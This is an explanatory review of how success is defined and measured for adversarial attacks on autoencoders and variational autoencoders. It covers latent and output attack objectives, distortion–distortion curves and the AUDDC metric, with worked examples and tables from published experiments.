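# What counts as a successful adversarial attack on a generative model that reconstructs its input

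## Why an attack on a reconstruction has no yes-or-no outcome

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input that makes the model produce a wrong output. Much of the research on such attacks concerns image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label such as "cat" or "7". An attack on a classifier succeeds if the label is wrong. Other models return a whole picture. The standard example is an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. An attacker can spoil the rebuilt image or steer it towards a different one, but researchers have not agreed on how spoiled the image must be for the attack to count as successful.

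Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, described a scenario for such an attack. Two people share pictures over a network. To save bandwidth, they hold copies of the same trained autoencoder, so the sender transmits only a short list of numbers encoding the picture, and the receiver's copy rebuilds it. The attacker cannot change the data in transit but has a copy of the model. They put a picture of a kitten on a web page, altered so slightly that it still looks like a kitten. The sender picks it, compresses it and sends it, and the receiver sees something else, for instance a request to pay money into the attacker's bank account. Someone who stores compressed pictures and opens them later runs the same risk. Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, imagined a similar attack in which the sender transmits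 one contract and the receiver sees a different one.

If an attack makes the model reconstruct a picture of a kitten as a payment request, it has clearly succeeded. But the output may instead be a blurred kitten, or a smear in which a reader who knows what to look for can make out a few letters. Nothing in the model determines how far the output must change from the kitten toward the payment request for the attack to count as a success.

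### How the model rebuilds an image

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which maps the image to a short list of numbers called the latent code, and a decoder, which maps the code back to an image. The code is much smaller than the image. For handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values, Kos and colleagues used codes of 50 numbers. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder until the output resembles the input. In a plain autoencoder, training can simply minimise the L2 (Euclidean) distance between the two images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences.

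Most of the work on attacks concerns a variant, the variational autoencoder or VAE, which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced. Its encoder returns a probability distribution over codes, usually a Gaussian with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the code. Training maximises the sum of two terms:

E[log p(x | z)] − KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

Here x is the image, z a code, q(z | x) the encoder's distribution over codes for that image, and p(z) a fixed reference distribution, normally a standard Gaussian. The first term, the reconstruction term, grows as the decoder, given codes drawn from q(z | x), assigns more probability to the original image. The second subtracts the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much q(z | x) differs from p(z) and is zero when they are identical. This keeps the codes for all images close to the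 reference distribution. The two terms conflict because codes that are closer together are harder for the decoder to tell apart.

The VAE samples its code as z = μ + σε, where ε is Gaussian noise drawn anew each time, so the same picture put in twice gives slightly different codes and reconstructions. Experimenters have to decide how to handle this variation before they measure anything. In *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016) sampled every data point 100 times and reported the average. For their main results, Kos and colleagues used the mean μ as the code instead of sampling, after a separate check in which sampling made little visible difference on most examples.

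These models are still widely used. According to *Lens* (2026), a report on training text-to-image models, diffusion-based image generators commonly use a VAE to convert between pixels and the compressed representation they work in.

### What a classifier supplies

Write f for a classifier, x for the original image and x* for the altered one. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label will do, and Kos and colleagues state the problem as follows:

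minimise ‖x* − x‖ subject to f(x*) ≠ f(x)

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular label t, and the condition becomes f(x*) = t. With or without a target, the condition either holds or fails, so the attacker can stop searching once it holds. An evaluator can fix a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make, and measure the share of images on which the attack succeeds within it.

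The criterion works because a classifier picks from a finite list of labels, and two labels are either the same or different. It also requires that x* still has the same true label as x. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) makes this requirement explicit by defining an oracle O that gives the true label of any image. In the broadest sense, an adversarial example is any input built so that f(x*) ≠ O(x*). Nobody can compute O, so researchers allow only changes smaller than some ε and assume that these leave O(x*) = O(x).

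The assumption that a small change preserves the correct label can fail. Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. They also tested a classifier that, for 87% of test digits, was correct and mathematically guaranteed to keep its answer under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On altered digits within that limit, it agreed with human labellers in 60% of cases when a program had made the alterations and in 12% when people had made them by hand, because it kept its answer when the correct one had changed. So even in classification, the yes-or-no outcome is less reliable than it looks. Tramèr and colleagues repaired this by showing the altered image to several people and asking what digit it was. They counted a label as changed when more than 70% agreed on a new one.

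They also proved that it is as hard as building a perfect classifier to build a distance measure that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. This result matters more when a model outputs pictures than when it outputs labels. Ordinary pixel distance falls well short of such a measure. In one of their illustrations, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by the same L2 distance as adding random noise that leaves the bird clearly visible.

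### No step, and no true answer

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, observe that a VAE's output has no step change comparable to a change of predicted class, and that any change to the input changes the output. The conditions for a successful attack on a classifier are therefore useless if applied word for word to a reconstruction. Every attack meets the condition that the output differs from what it was, even if the change is faint and untargeted, and a VAE with sampling switched on meets it without any attack. The condition that the output equals the target is practically never met, because it requires an exact match across the whole image, which for a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels means 12,288 numbers. Camuto and colleagues respond by fixing a radius of acceptable change around the clean reconstruction,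 the model's output for the unaltered input, but this leaves open who chooses the radius.

A reconstruction has no obvious counterpart to the true label used to judge a classifier. If the input itself were the correct output, the model would fail on every image, because compression always loses some detail. Allowing a margin of error helps only if we know which errors matter. Changing one digit in a sum of money may alter only a handful of pixels but change the meaning of a contract, while a slight blur may alter every pixel on the page and do no harm.

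Kos and colleagues define an attack as successful if an oracle, meaning a reliable judge, would place the output in the class the attacker wanted. For large batches, they propose using a trained classifier as the judge. They suggest that an attacker who needs only one success can look through the results and keep whichever seems best. They also mention an attacker who wants the same digits to come out in a different handwriting, perhaps to help with a forgery, which is a change that class labels wouldn't capture. For photographs of faces, which have no natural classes, they had to judge the outputs by eye.

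Attacks on large language models also lack a yes-or-no outcome. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that these attacks no longer have the clear goals that attacks on classifiers had. When a model writes free text, whether an output is harmful enough to count as a successful attack becomes a matter of opinion, and the automatic judges that researchers use have weaknesses too. With images, researchers can at least compute a distance, but it is hard to know what that distance means.

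### The unattacked model has no pass mark

Tabacof and colleagues looked for a settled standard for a good reconstruction, so that an attack could be counted as successful if it pushed the output below that standard. They concluded that no such standard exists, and that there can therefore be no clear-cut criterion for a successful attack. They cited *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015), which had shown that the usual standards can give very different results.

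One such standard is likelihood, the probability a model assigns to real images it has not seen. Another is how convincing the model's own pictures look. Theis and colleagues mix a good model with a source of noise, so that 99 outputs in 100 are noise. The log-likelihood drops by at most log 100, about 4.61 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information). The gap between two models can be thousands of nats, even on colour images of only 32 by 32 pixels, so this drop is relatively small although nearly all the pictures are now worthless. A lookup table that stores training images and returns them produces perfect pictures but has poor likelihood on new images.

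Usefulness is a third, separate measure. The noisy mixture can fill in missing pixels in a real image about as well as the good model alone, because its noise component is so unlikely to have produced a real image that it carries almost no weight in the answer. Theis and colleagues conclude that an evaluation has to match the intended application. Compression requires a model that gives every plausible image a reasonable probability, while some restoration tasks require only one plausible image, whether or not it matches the original.

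Pixel distance can be misleading. In one test, small photographs were shifted two pixels down and across, a change that is hard to see. The image closest to a shifted photograph by L2 distance could then be a different photograph. In such a case, an evaluator who relied on that distance would rate the harmless shift as worse than replacing the picture with a different one.

Some of the model's ordinary failings, mainly blur, also look like the effects of an attack. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) explains how blur arises in the related task of restoring damaged images. When several originals could have led to the same damaged picture, the guess with the smallest expected squared error is their average, weighted by probability, and an average of valid images need not be a valid image. Blau and Michaeli added noise to a sheet of 100 small handwritten digits and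 blanks, applied the estimator with the lowest mean squared error, and got smudges that no longer looked like anything in the collection. They then proved that, for every measure of closeness to the original, there is a point past which a restoration can come closer only by looking less natural. Their setting requires that the original be impossible to recover exactly, and an autoencoder that discards information is in much the same position.

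*On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (2019) extends the proof to the error rate of a classifier used to recognise what the restored image shows. A model cannot maximise closeness to the original, natural appearance and recognisability all at once. An attack might damage any of the three, and the model's designer has already traded some of one for another.

A VAE with better reconstruction scores can lead to worse images from a diffusion model trained on its latent codes. *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID* (2026), which covers 13 publicly available VAEs and a diffusion model trained on each, offers a geometric explanation. Well-separated codes help the decoder tell images apart, but they leave gaps between them, and a generator that lands in a gap produces an unrealistic image. *KVAE* (2026), which presents a family of VAEs, also warns that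 reconstruction scores are an unreliable guide to the finished generator's performance. The damage an attack does to a VAE's reconstructions is therefore a poor measure of the damage to a generator built on it.

### What the attacker optimises

Attackers still need something to optimise, and for targeted attacks the literature has settled on two objectives. Write x for the original image, d for the distortion added to it, t for the target image, and enc and dec for the encoder and decoder. The output attack works on the final picture:

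minimise ‖dec(enc(x + d)) − t‖ + C‖d‖

The latent attack works on the code and leaves the decoder to do the rest:

minimise KL( enc(x + d) ‖ enc(t) ) + C‖d‖

This is the form Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues give for VAEs. For plain autoencoders, whose codes are single points, Tabacof and colleagues found that an L2 distance between codes was enough. In both attacks the model's weights stay fixed, the altered image's pixel values must stay within the valid range, and the constant C determines how heavily the attack penalizes distortion of the input. A large C keeps the altered image almost identical to the original and the output almost unchanged. At C = 0 there is no penalty, and the attacker can simply turn the input into the target.

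When attacking a classifier, the attacker can find C by trying a value, checking whether the label flips, and repeatedly halving the search range to approach the border between success and failure. Tabacof and colleagues noted that this procedure fails for autoencoders because there is no such border. They examined a range of C values instead of choosing one.

The missing criterion also makes results hard to compare. Tabacof and colleagues reported that their output attack failed because it only blurred the reconstruction. Kos and colleagues thought it sounded much like one of their own attacks, which they called very successful. The two groups used different models, and Kos and colleagues steered the output towards the model's reconstruction of the target instead of the target itself. But when Kos and colleagues inspected their results on photographs of house numbers, only about 5 in 100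 outputs of that attack could pass for the intended zero, compared with roughly 85 in 100 for the latent attack. Without a shared test, readers can't tell how much of the disagreement came from the attacks and how much from different meanings of "successful".

Untargeted attacks have it worse. The natural objective is to push the output, or the code, as far as possible from where it was. Kos and colleagues tried this with codes and usually got nothing reasonable, because the distance can always grow and the search has no reason to stop. The remedy in current work is a budget. Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, write the output version as

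maximise ‖dec(enc(x + d)) − dec(enc(x))‖ subject to ‖d‖ ≤ c

where c is the budget and the distance may be L2 or some other measure. The search now has a limit, and it ends with a number, the largest output change the attacker found. Whether that number is large enough to matter is a separate decision, and the formula contains nothing that would make it.

### Four images to compare with

Any such number also depends on what the evaluator measures the output against, and there are four candidates.

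The original input is the obvious reference for judging an attacked reconstruction, and training uses it too, but the distance to it includes errors the model makes without an attack. Camuto and colleagues and Ramanaik and colleagues remove those errors by comparing with the clean reconstruction, which is the model's output for the unaltered input. For targeted attacks, Tabacof and colleagues and Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues measure the distance to the target image. Another possible reference is the model's reconstruction of the target. Kos and colleagues aim their output attack at it, and Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021), in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, compare outputs with both it and the clean reconstruction.

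An invented example with four pixels shows how much the outcome depends on the choice of reference. Pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white. The original has two white pixels followed by two black ones, and the target is the reverse. The model blurs both images slightly, the target more than the original. Under attack, it returns (0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6). Suppose an evaluator calls an untargeted attack successful when the output lies more than 1.0 from the reference, and a targeted attack successful when it lies less than 0.5 from the reference.

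| Compared with | Pixels | L2 distance from the output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.2 | Untargeted attack succeeds |
| Clean reconstruction | 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8 | Untargeted attack fails |
| Target | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.8 | Targeted attack fails |
| Reconstruction of the target | 0.3, 0.3, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.2 | Targeted attack succeeds |

The output is the same in every row. When it is compared with the original, the 0.4 of error that the model made before the attack counts toward the attack's success. When it is compared with the target, even the unaltered target would fail as an input, because the model's reconstruction of it is 0.6 away from it, outside the limit of 0.5. The limits are as arbitrary as the references. Lowering the first limit from 1.0 to 0.7 would turn the failure in the second row into a success.

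Now suppose the attack produces a plain grey image, with every pixel at 0.5. The clean reconstruction was 1.6 from the target and the grey image is 1.0 from it. The attack has therefore closed more than a third of the distance, even though a person would see no trace of the target in the image.

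## Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016): plotting input change against output change

Tabacof and colleagues knew of no earlier attacks on autoencoders, so the only scoring methods available were those for classifiers. One of these, from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), is to search for the value of C that gives the smallest successful distortion.

Tabacof's master's dissertation, *Exploring Adversarial Images in Deep Neural Networks* (2017), which includes the autoencoder work, describes how the search for C starts. C here multiplies the attack term instead of the distortion. The program doubles C until the label flips, which gives it one value that fails and one that succeeds, and then it repeatedly halves the range between them. An autoencoder has no label to flip, so this search can't start.

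Another option is to limit the input change in advance. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, capped the change to each pixel and increased the model's error as much as they could within that cap. Tabacof and colleagues found that allowing only imperceptible changes was too restrictive for autoencoders, because the reconstructions didn't look enough like the targets. They therefore ran the attack at many values of C and plotted every result.

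### The protocol and the two axes

Tabacof, Tavares and Valle attacked a VAE and, for comparison, a plain autoencoder on each of two standard collections of small images. MNIST contains handwritten digits, here in pure black and white, and SVHN contains colour photographs of house numbers. The codes had 20 numbers for MNIST and 100 for SVHN.

Tabacof, Tavares and Valle picked 25 pairs of original and target images at random. For each pair they ran the latent attack with 100 values of C, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 2^-20 (about a millionth) to 2^20 (about a million), for a total of 2,500 attacks per model. After each attack they measured the L2 distance between the altered input and the original, and between the output and the target.

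For the VAEs, the output distance is the average of the 100 samples' distances to the target. Averaging the images first and then measuring the distance would have given a different result, because an average image is smoother and can be closer to the target than the individual outputs typically are.

Each pair of images gives one curve, with input distortion on the horizontal axis and remaining distance to the target on the vertical axis. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues later named this graph the distortion–distortion plot. Raw distances vary from pair to pair, so Tabacof and colleagues rescaled both axes. If r( ) stands for the model's reconstruction, x for the original, t for the target and d for the distortion, the rescaling amounts to:

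horizontal = ‖d‖ / ‖t − x‖

vertical = ( ‖r(x + d) − t‖ − ‖r(t) − t‖ ) / ( ‖r(x) − t‖ − ‖r(t) − t‖ )

On the horizontal axis, 0 means the attacker has changed nothing, and 1 means they have changed the image as much as replacing it with the target would. On the vertical axis, 1 means the output is as far from the target as the clean reconstruction was, and 0 means it is as close as the model gets when given the target itself. Subtracting ‖r(t) − t‖ keeps the model's ordinary blur from counting against the attacker.

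In the four-pixel example from the previous section, the clean reconstruction was 1.6 from the target, the target's own reconstruction was 0.6 from it, and the attacked output was 0.8 from it. The vertical value is (0.8 − 0.6) / (1.6 − 0.6) = 0.2, so the attack covered 80% of the available distance. The original and the target are 2.0 apart, so if the attacker changed the input by 0.5, the horizontal value is 0.5 / 2.0 = 0.25.

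### A nearly straight line, then a hinge

Distortions of the size that fools classifiers barely changed the reconstructions. Tabacof and colleagues had to distort the input heavily to get an output very close to the target's reconstruction. By adjusting C by hand, they could find compromises in which the output approached the target and the altered input still resembled the original.

Between the extremes, the curves were nearly straight for both datasets and both kinds of autoencoder, so each gain for the attacker required a proportional increase in distortion. The researchers had hoped for a sudden drop somewhere along the scale. A drop would have partly supplied the missing success test, because an evaluator could have counted an attack as successful once it passed that point. A nearly straight line has no such point, so evaluators have to choose a cut-off themselves.

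A perfectly faithful model would also produce a straight line. If an autoencoder copied its input exactly, the attacker could do no better than blend the original with the target, and moving the input a tenth of the way to the target would move the output a tenth of the way. The line would run from the top left corner of the plot to the bottom right. A real autoencoder is therefore weaker the more steeply its line falls compared with this one. If its line reaches the bottom at 0.5, moving the input a tenth of the way moves the output two tenths. Tabacof left open what makes the slope steeper or flatter, but noted that a defender would want it as flat as possible.

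All the curves stopped falling well before the horizontal axis reached 1. Tabacof and colleagues called this point the hinge. It occurs where the altered image's latent code becomes practically the same as the target's. The decoder receives only the code, so beyond the hinge it returns the model's reconstruction of the target, and further distortion doesn't help the attacker. If the hinge is at 0.5, the altered image reaches the target's code when it is only half as far from the original as the target is.

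The researchers measured resistance by the position of the hinge, which lies further right when the attack needs more distortion. The hinge is the closest the plot has to a natural threshold, but it marks complete success. A receiver might mistake the output for the target at much lower distortion, and at the hinge the sender might already notice that something is wrong with the input. The hinge's position also depends on the attack, since a better search might reach the same code with less distortion.

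By this measure, VAEs were slightly more resistant than plain autoencoders, and the MNIST models were much more resistant than the SVHN ones. The second result did not surprise Tabacof and colleagues, because large, complex models seemed more vulnerable in general. Two years later, Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues, a team that included two of the 2016 researchers, expected SVHN to be harder to attack than MNIST but again found it easier. The 2016 experiment can't show whether the images, the network design or the code length caused the gap between MNIST and SVHN, because the MNIST models used fully connected layers and short codes, while the SVHN models used convolutional layers and codes five times as long.

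### The same experiment on classifiers

Tabacof and colleagues then attacked classifiers on the same two datasets, again over a range of C. They recorded the probabilities the classifier gave to the original and target classes, and aligned the results at the distortion where the two were equal, which is where the attack begins to succeed. The target's probability barely changed at first, then rose sharply, which was the sudden change they had hoped to see with autoencoders.

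They suspected that the probability scale was responsible. A classifier first computes a score z for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, a step known as softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

These scores are usually called logits. Tabacof and colleagues converted each probability p back to a logit with the formula log(p / (1 − p)), which for two classes equals the difference between the two scores. The curves were close to straight again on this scale.

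In an invented two-class example of the effect, the logit of the target class is −6 + 12d, where d is the distortion on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Distortion d | Logit of target class | Probability of target class | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.002 | Original |
| 0.25 | −3 | 0.05 | Original |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Tie |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.95 | Target |
| 1 | 6 | 0.998 | Target |

Every step adds 3 to the logit. The first and last steps add less than 0.05 to the probability, and the two middle steps add about 0.45 each.

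Tabacof and colleagues concluded that attacks on classifiers involve the same proportional trade-off as attacks on autoencoders, but that converting logits to probabilities (normalisation) hides it. They also thought that normalisation gives the attacker better compromises than an autoencoder allows, because it turns a modest change in the logit into a large change in probability.

### Where the yes-or-no outcome comes from

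Normalisation does explain the steep curve, but it doesn't explain why an attack on a classifier has a definite moment of success. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines the label as the class with the highest probability. That class also has the highest logit, because softmax never changes the order of the scores, and *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2017) uses this equality in its analysis. In the table, the label changes at d = 0.5 whichever column one reads. If the designer removed softmax and took the label straight from the scores, an attacker would need the same amount of distortion.

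Normalisation doesn't move the border, but it could affect how easily an attacker finds that distortion. Carlini and Wagner showed that the choice of function to optimise can make a large difference to an attack.

An attack on a classifier has a yes-or-no outcome because the classifier picks the top class, which discards everything about the scores except which is largest. An autoencoder has no equivalent step. An evaluator could produce a sudden jump by passing the distance to the target through an S-shaped function, but would have to choose where the jump falls, whereas in a classifier it falls where two scores are equal.

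A classifier picks the class with the highest score, which also suggests a better reason why classifiers are easier to fool. Cubuk and colleagues estimate the distortion an attack needs as the gap between the top score and another class's score, divided by the rate at which distortion closes that gap. In more than 95% of the successful attacks they examined with one fast method, at small and moderate distortions, the class that started second was the first to overtake the top class. Many images start with the top two scores almost equal, so a small distortion is enough to change the classifier's answer. A targeted attack on an autoencoder has to move the whole output image most of the way to another one, with no close alternative to switch to.

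Tabacof and colleagues also took their straight lines as support for Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. In a linear function of n pixels with weights of average size m, changing every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the score adds εmn to it. With enough pixels, changes too small to see add up to a large change in the score. Goodfellow and colleagues had already plotted the ten class scores for an MNIST digit against the size of the distortion and found them conspicuously piecewise linear (made up of straight segments).

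Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the assumption behind this explanation. They computed exactly where a network switches from one linear piece to the next along the line between an image and its adversarial version. The line crossed many pieces, typically more than a line of the same length in a random direction did, whereas the assumption implies that both images lie on the same piece. Along the line, the gradient, which gives the score's sensitivity to each pixel, differed from its starting value by more than 250% on average.

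The two findings can both be true. Only the part of the gradient that points along the line affects how fast the score rises there, so the score can climb fairly steadily while the rest of the gradient changes a lot. Also, each point on Tabacof and colleagues' curves comes from a separate attack with its own distortion. A straight curve shows how much more distortion the attacker needs for each further gain, which is weak evidence about whether the network is linear.

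### Limits of the plot

Tabacof and colleagues compared models by looking at sets of 25 curves. This method gives better evidence for a large difference, like the one between the two datasets, than for the slight advantage they reported for VAEs. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues objected that the method allows only qualitative analysis, and replaced it with a single number, the area under the curve.

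Rescaling the axes makes different pairs comparable but hides how visible the distortion is. Suppose one original and target are 10 units apart with a hinge at 0.4, and another pair is 5 units apart with a hinge at 0.6. The second pair looks more resistant, yet the attacker changed its original by 3 units, compared with 4 for the first.

Both axes also use L2 distance as a proxy for visual similarity. The plain grey image from the four-pixel example has a vertical value of 0.4, so that attack would appear to have made 60% of the possible progress. On the horizontal axis, L2 distance can instead overstate the visual change, as with the slightly shifted photographs.

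Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly, and left the search for a good one to future work. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared several measures with human perception in a behavioural study. Neither L2 nor any other p-norm fit people's perception of small changes. Structural similarity, which compares patterns instead of single pixels, did not fit either, and nor did distances between a neural network's internal representations of the images. Replacing L2 with one of these measures would therefore not by itself fix the plot.

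## Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018): the area under the trade-off curve

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues designed the area under the distortion–distortion curve (AUDDC) to rank models without having to decide when an attack has succeeded.

### Computing the area

For each pair of original and target images, the evaluator runs the attack at many values of C and plots the results on the rescaled axes from the previous section. They then join neighbouring points with straight lines and measure the area underneath. Each strip between two neighbouring points is a trapezoid. If h is a point's horizontal value and v its vertical value, the total is:

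AUDDC = Σ_i (h_(i+1) − h_i) × (v_i + v_(i+1)) / 2

The whole square has an area of 1. A score near 1 means the output barely moved towards the target even when the attacker changed the input a lot. A score near 0 means a small change was enough to produce the model's reconstruction of the target. The model's score is the average over many image pairs.

Take an invented attack that makes gradual progress, through the points (0, 1), (0.2, 0.6), (0.4, 0.1) and (1, 0).

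| Input distortion | Height at each end | Area of the strip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1 and 0.6 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07 |
| 0.4 to 1 | 0.1 and 0 | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 |
| Total | | 0.26 |

An attack that works suddenly, with a curve through (0, 1), (0.25, 1), (0.27, 0) and (1, 0), also scores 0.26, because its strips have areas of 0.25, 0.01 and 0. At a distortion of 0.2, however, the gradual attack has covered 40% of the distance to the target, while the sudden attack has covered none. At 0.3, the sudden attack has reached the target, while the gradual attack has covered 65% of the distance.

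If a curve falls in a straight line to a hinge and then stays at zero, its area is half the hinge's horizontal position. The curves Tabacof and colleagues found had roughly this shape, so a score of 0.26 corresponds to a hinge at about 0.52. The diagonal line of a perfect copier would score 0.5, so a score above 0.5 means the attack did worse than simple blending would against a perfect copier.

Varying C is also a poor way to detect a sudden attack. The output attack minimises a weighted sum of the two quantities on the axes. Whatever the value of C, every point on the sudden curve between (0, 1) and (0.27, 0) has a larger weighted sum than at least one of those two ends, so a perfect optimiser would return only the ends. The evaluator would join them with a diagonal line and get a score of about 0.14, roughly half the true area. To find the drop, the evaluator would have to set a series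 of limits on input distortion and look for the best attack within each. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) replaces the penalty with an explicit limit to make comparisons more consistent.

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues don't specify how to extend a curve whose last point falls short of the right-hand edge. If an attack gets stuck near its starting point, extending the curve horizontally gives a score of almost 1, while joining it to the bottom right corner gives about 0.5.

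### The experiment

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues used MNIST, SVHN and CelebA, a set of colour photographs of celebrities' faces. They attacked a plain VAE with fully connected layers, a convolutional VAE, and DRAW, a recurrent VAE that draws its output in steps.

At each step, DRAW's encoder receives the input image and the difference between that image and the picture drawn so far. It produces a new code, which the decoder uses to add to the picture. An attention mechanism can restrict each step to a small window, 8 by 8 pixels for MNIST. Tabacof and colleagues had suggested in 2016 that this feedback might make DRAW harder to attack, because the model keeps correcting its own errors.

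The researchers ran DRAW with 1 step and with 16, each with attention on and off, which brought the total to six model configurations. They trained each configuration with a short code and a long one (32 or 128 numbers for the digits, 256 or 2,048 for the faces) and ran both latent and output attacks. Six configurations, three datasets, two code lengths and two kinds of attack make 72 conditions.

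For each dataset, they drew 20 image pairs at random and used the same pairs for every model. They attacked each pair with C set to zero and to 50 other values over the same range as in 2016. To allow for the VAE's random sampling, they repeated the attack 128 times for each point and averaged the distances. The experiment produced 73,440 points from about 9.4 million attacks.

They compared the scores using an analysis of variance, which tests whether the averages of several groups differ by more than the variation within the groups would explain. They then ran Tukey tests, which compare the groups two at a time and adjust for the number of comparisons. For each factor, every pair of levels differed significantly, with all p-values below 0.015.

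These tests make it unlikely that the differences in AUDDC came from the choice of image pairs. They can't show whether AUDDC is a good measure of an attack's success. Each network was also trained only once, so the tests don't show how much a score varies between training runs.

### One model, two very different scores

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues multiplied the scores by 100. Each cell below lists the score under latent attacks, then the score under output attacks.

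| Model | MNIST | SVHN | CelebA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 27 / 35 | 19 / 19 | 31 / 27 | 25 / 27 |
| Convolutional VAE | 35 / 56 | 18 / 19 | 28 / 24 | 27 / 33 |
| DRAW, 1 step, no attention | 27 / 38 | 9 / 13 | 21 / 31 | 19 / 27 |
| DRAW, 1 step, attention | 35 / 48 | 27 / 27 | 36 / 35 | 33 / 37 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 71 / 29 | 74 / 21 | 81 / 29 | 75 / 26 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, attention | 91 / 69 | 96 / 34 | 97 / 40 | 95 / 47 |

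Under latent attacks, 16-step DRAW with attention averages 95 and looks almost impossible to attack. Under output attacks, it averages 47, and its score on SVHN falls from 96 to 34. Without attention, 16-step DRAW falls from 75 to 26, about level with the plain VAE. On MNIST it goes from the second most resistant model to the least. An AUDDC score therefore describes a model under a particular attack, and it has little meaning if the attack isn't reported.

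A simpler attack gives another reason to doubt that the score of 95 measures DRAW's resistance. An attacker could ignore the model's internals and fade the original image into the target. Against an autoencoder that reproduces faded images reasonably well, this would score about 50. Unless DRAW reproduces such images very badly, the latent attack did far worse than fading would, so its failure probably has more to do with the attack's weakness than with DRAW's resistance.

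In other cells, the output attack does worse than it should. It minimises a weighted sum of the two quantities on the plot, so with a perfect optimiser the latent attack could not score lower, apart from small errors due to the spacing of the C values. Yet on MNIST the latent attack scores lower against both the plain VAE (27 compared with 35) and the convolutional VAE (35 compared with 56). The optimiser must have missed better output attacks.

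Each score is therefore an upper limit on the model's resistance, which a better attack could lower. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues also report an average over both kinds of attack, which is 71 for 16-step DRAW with attention. The lower of the two scores is more relevant than the average, because an attacker would choose whichever attack works better. By the lower score, 16-step DRAW with attention is still the most resistant model on all three datasets, but it leads the next model on SVHN by only 7 points, compared with 22 under latent attacks.

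Other conclusions also depend on the type of attack. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues credit both the repeated steps and the attention mechanism for DRAW's resistance. Without attention, going from 1 step to 16 raises the average from 19 to 75 under latent attacks but barely changes it under output attacks, from 27 to 26. With attention, the extra steps raise the average under output attacks from 37 to 47.

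They also describe CelebA as the hardest dataset to attack. Their averages support this only for latent attacks, and only by a small margin (49 for CelebA and 47 for MNIST). Across both kinds of attack, CelebA averages 40 and MNIST 47.

Sun, Chen and Huang (2020) found the same gap between latent and output attacks in *Double Backpropagation for Training Autoencoders against Adversarial Attack*, where they used AUDDC to test a defence on the same model designs. The defence adds a training penalty based on how sharply the reconstruction error changes with the input. Two column headings in their table appear to be swapped, because the text reports higher scores with the defence and the table shows lower ones. If the text is right, 16-step DRAW with attention scored 0.93 on CelebA under latent attacks and 0.23 under output attacks without the defence, and 0.95 and 0.31 with it. An evaluator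 who ran only latent attacks would have concluded that the model hardly needed a defence.

AUDDC scores from the two groups don't match closely, even for the same design. On MNIST, the undefended 16-step DRAW with attention scored 0.91 under latent attacks in the original experiment and 0.69 in Sun and colleagues' experiment. Under output attacks, it scored 0.69 and 0.36 respectively. Differences in training, code length or image pairs could all have contributed, so comparing scores within one experiment is safer than comparing them between experiments.

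### Are latent or output attacks stronger?

In 2016, Tabacof and colleagues abandoned output attacks because the attacks only blurred the reconstruction. In the 2018 experiment, output attacks had an average AUDDC of 33, compared with 46 for latent attacks. Most of this difference comes from the 16-step versions of DRAW. Against the plain and convolutional VAEs, latent attacks were slightly stronger on average.

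Later papers nevertheless treated the latent attack as stronger in general. *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (Willetts, Camuto and colleagues, 2019) calls it the most effective attack known, and *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* calls it the best performing. Both cite Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues. The description is fair for the simpler VAEs in their experiment but wrong for 16-step DRAW.

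Kos and colleagues also found that the better attack depended on the data. The latent attack did much better on SVHN, but the two attacks did equally well on MNIST. On CelebA, the output attack gave better reconstructions of the target face with a slightly smaller change to the input (an average L2 distance of 8.98, compared with 9.78). Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues also found that output attacks did slightly better on CelebA against the plain and convolutional VAEs, but on SVHN they found almost no difference between the two attacks against those models.

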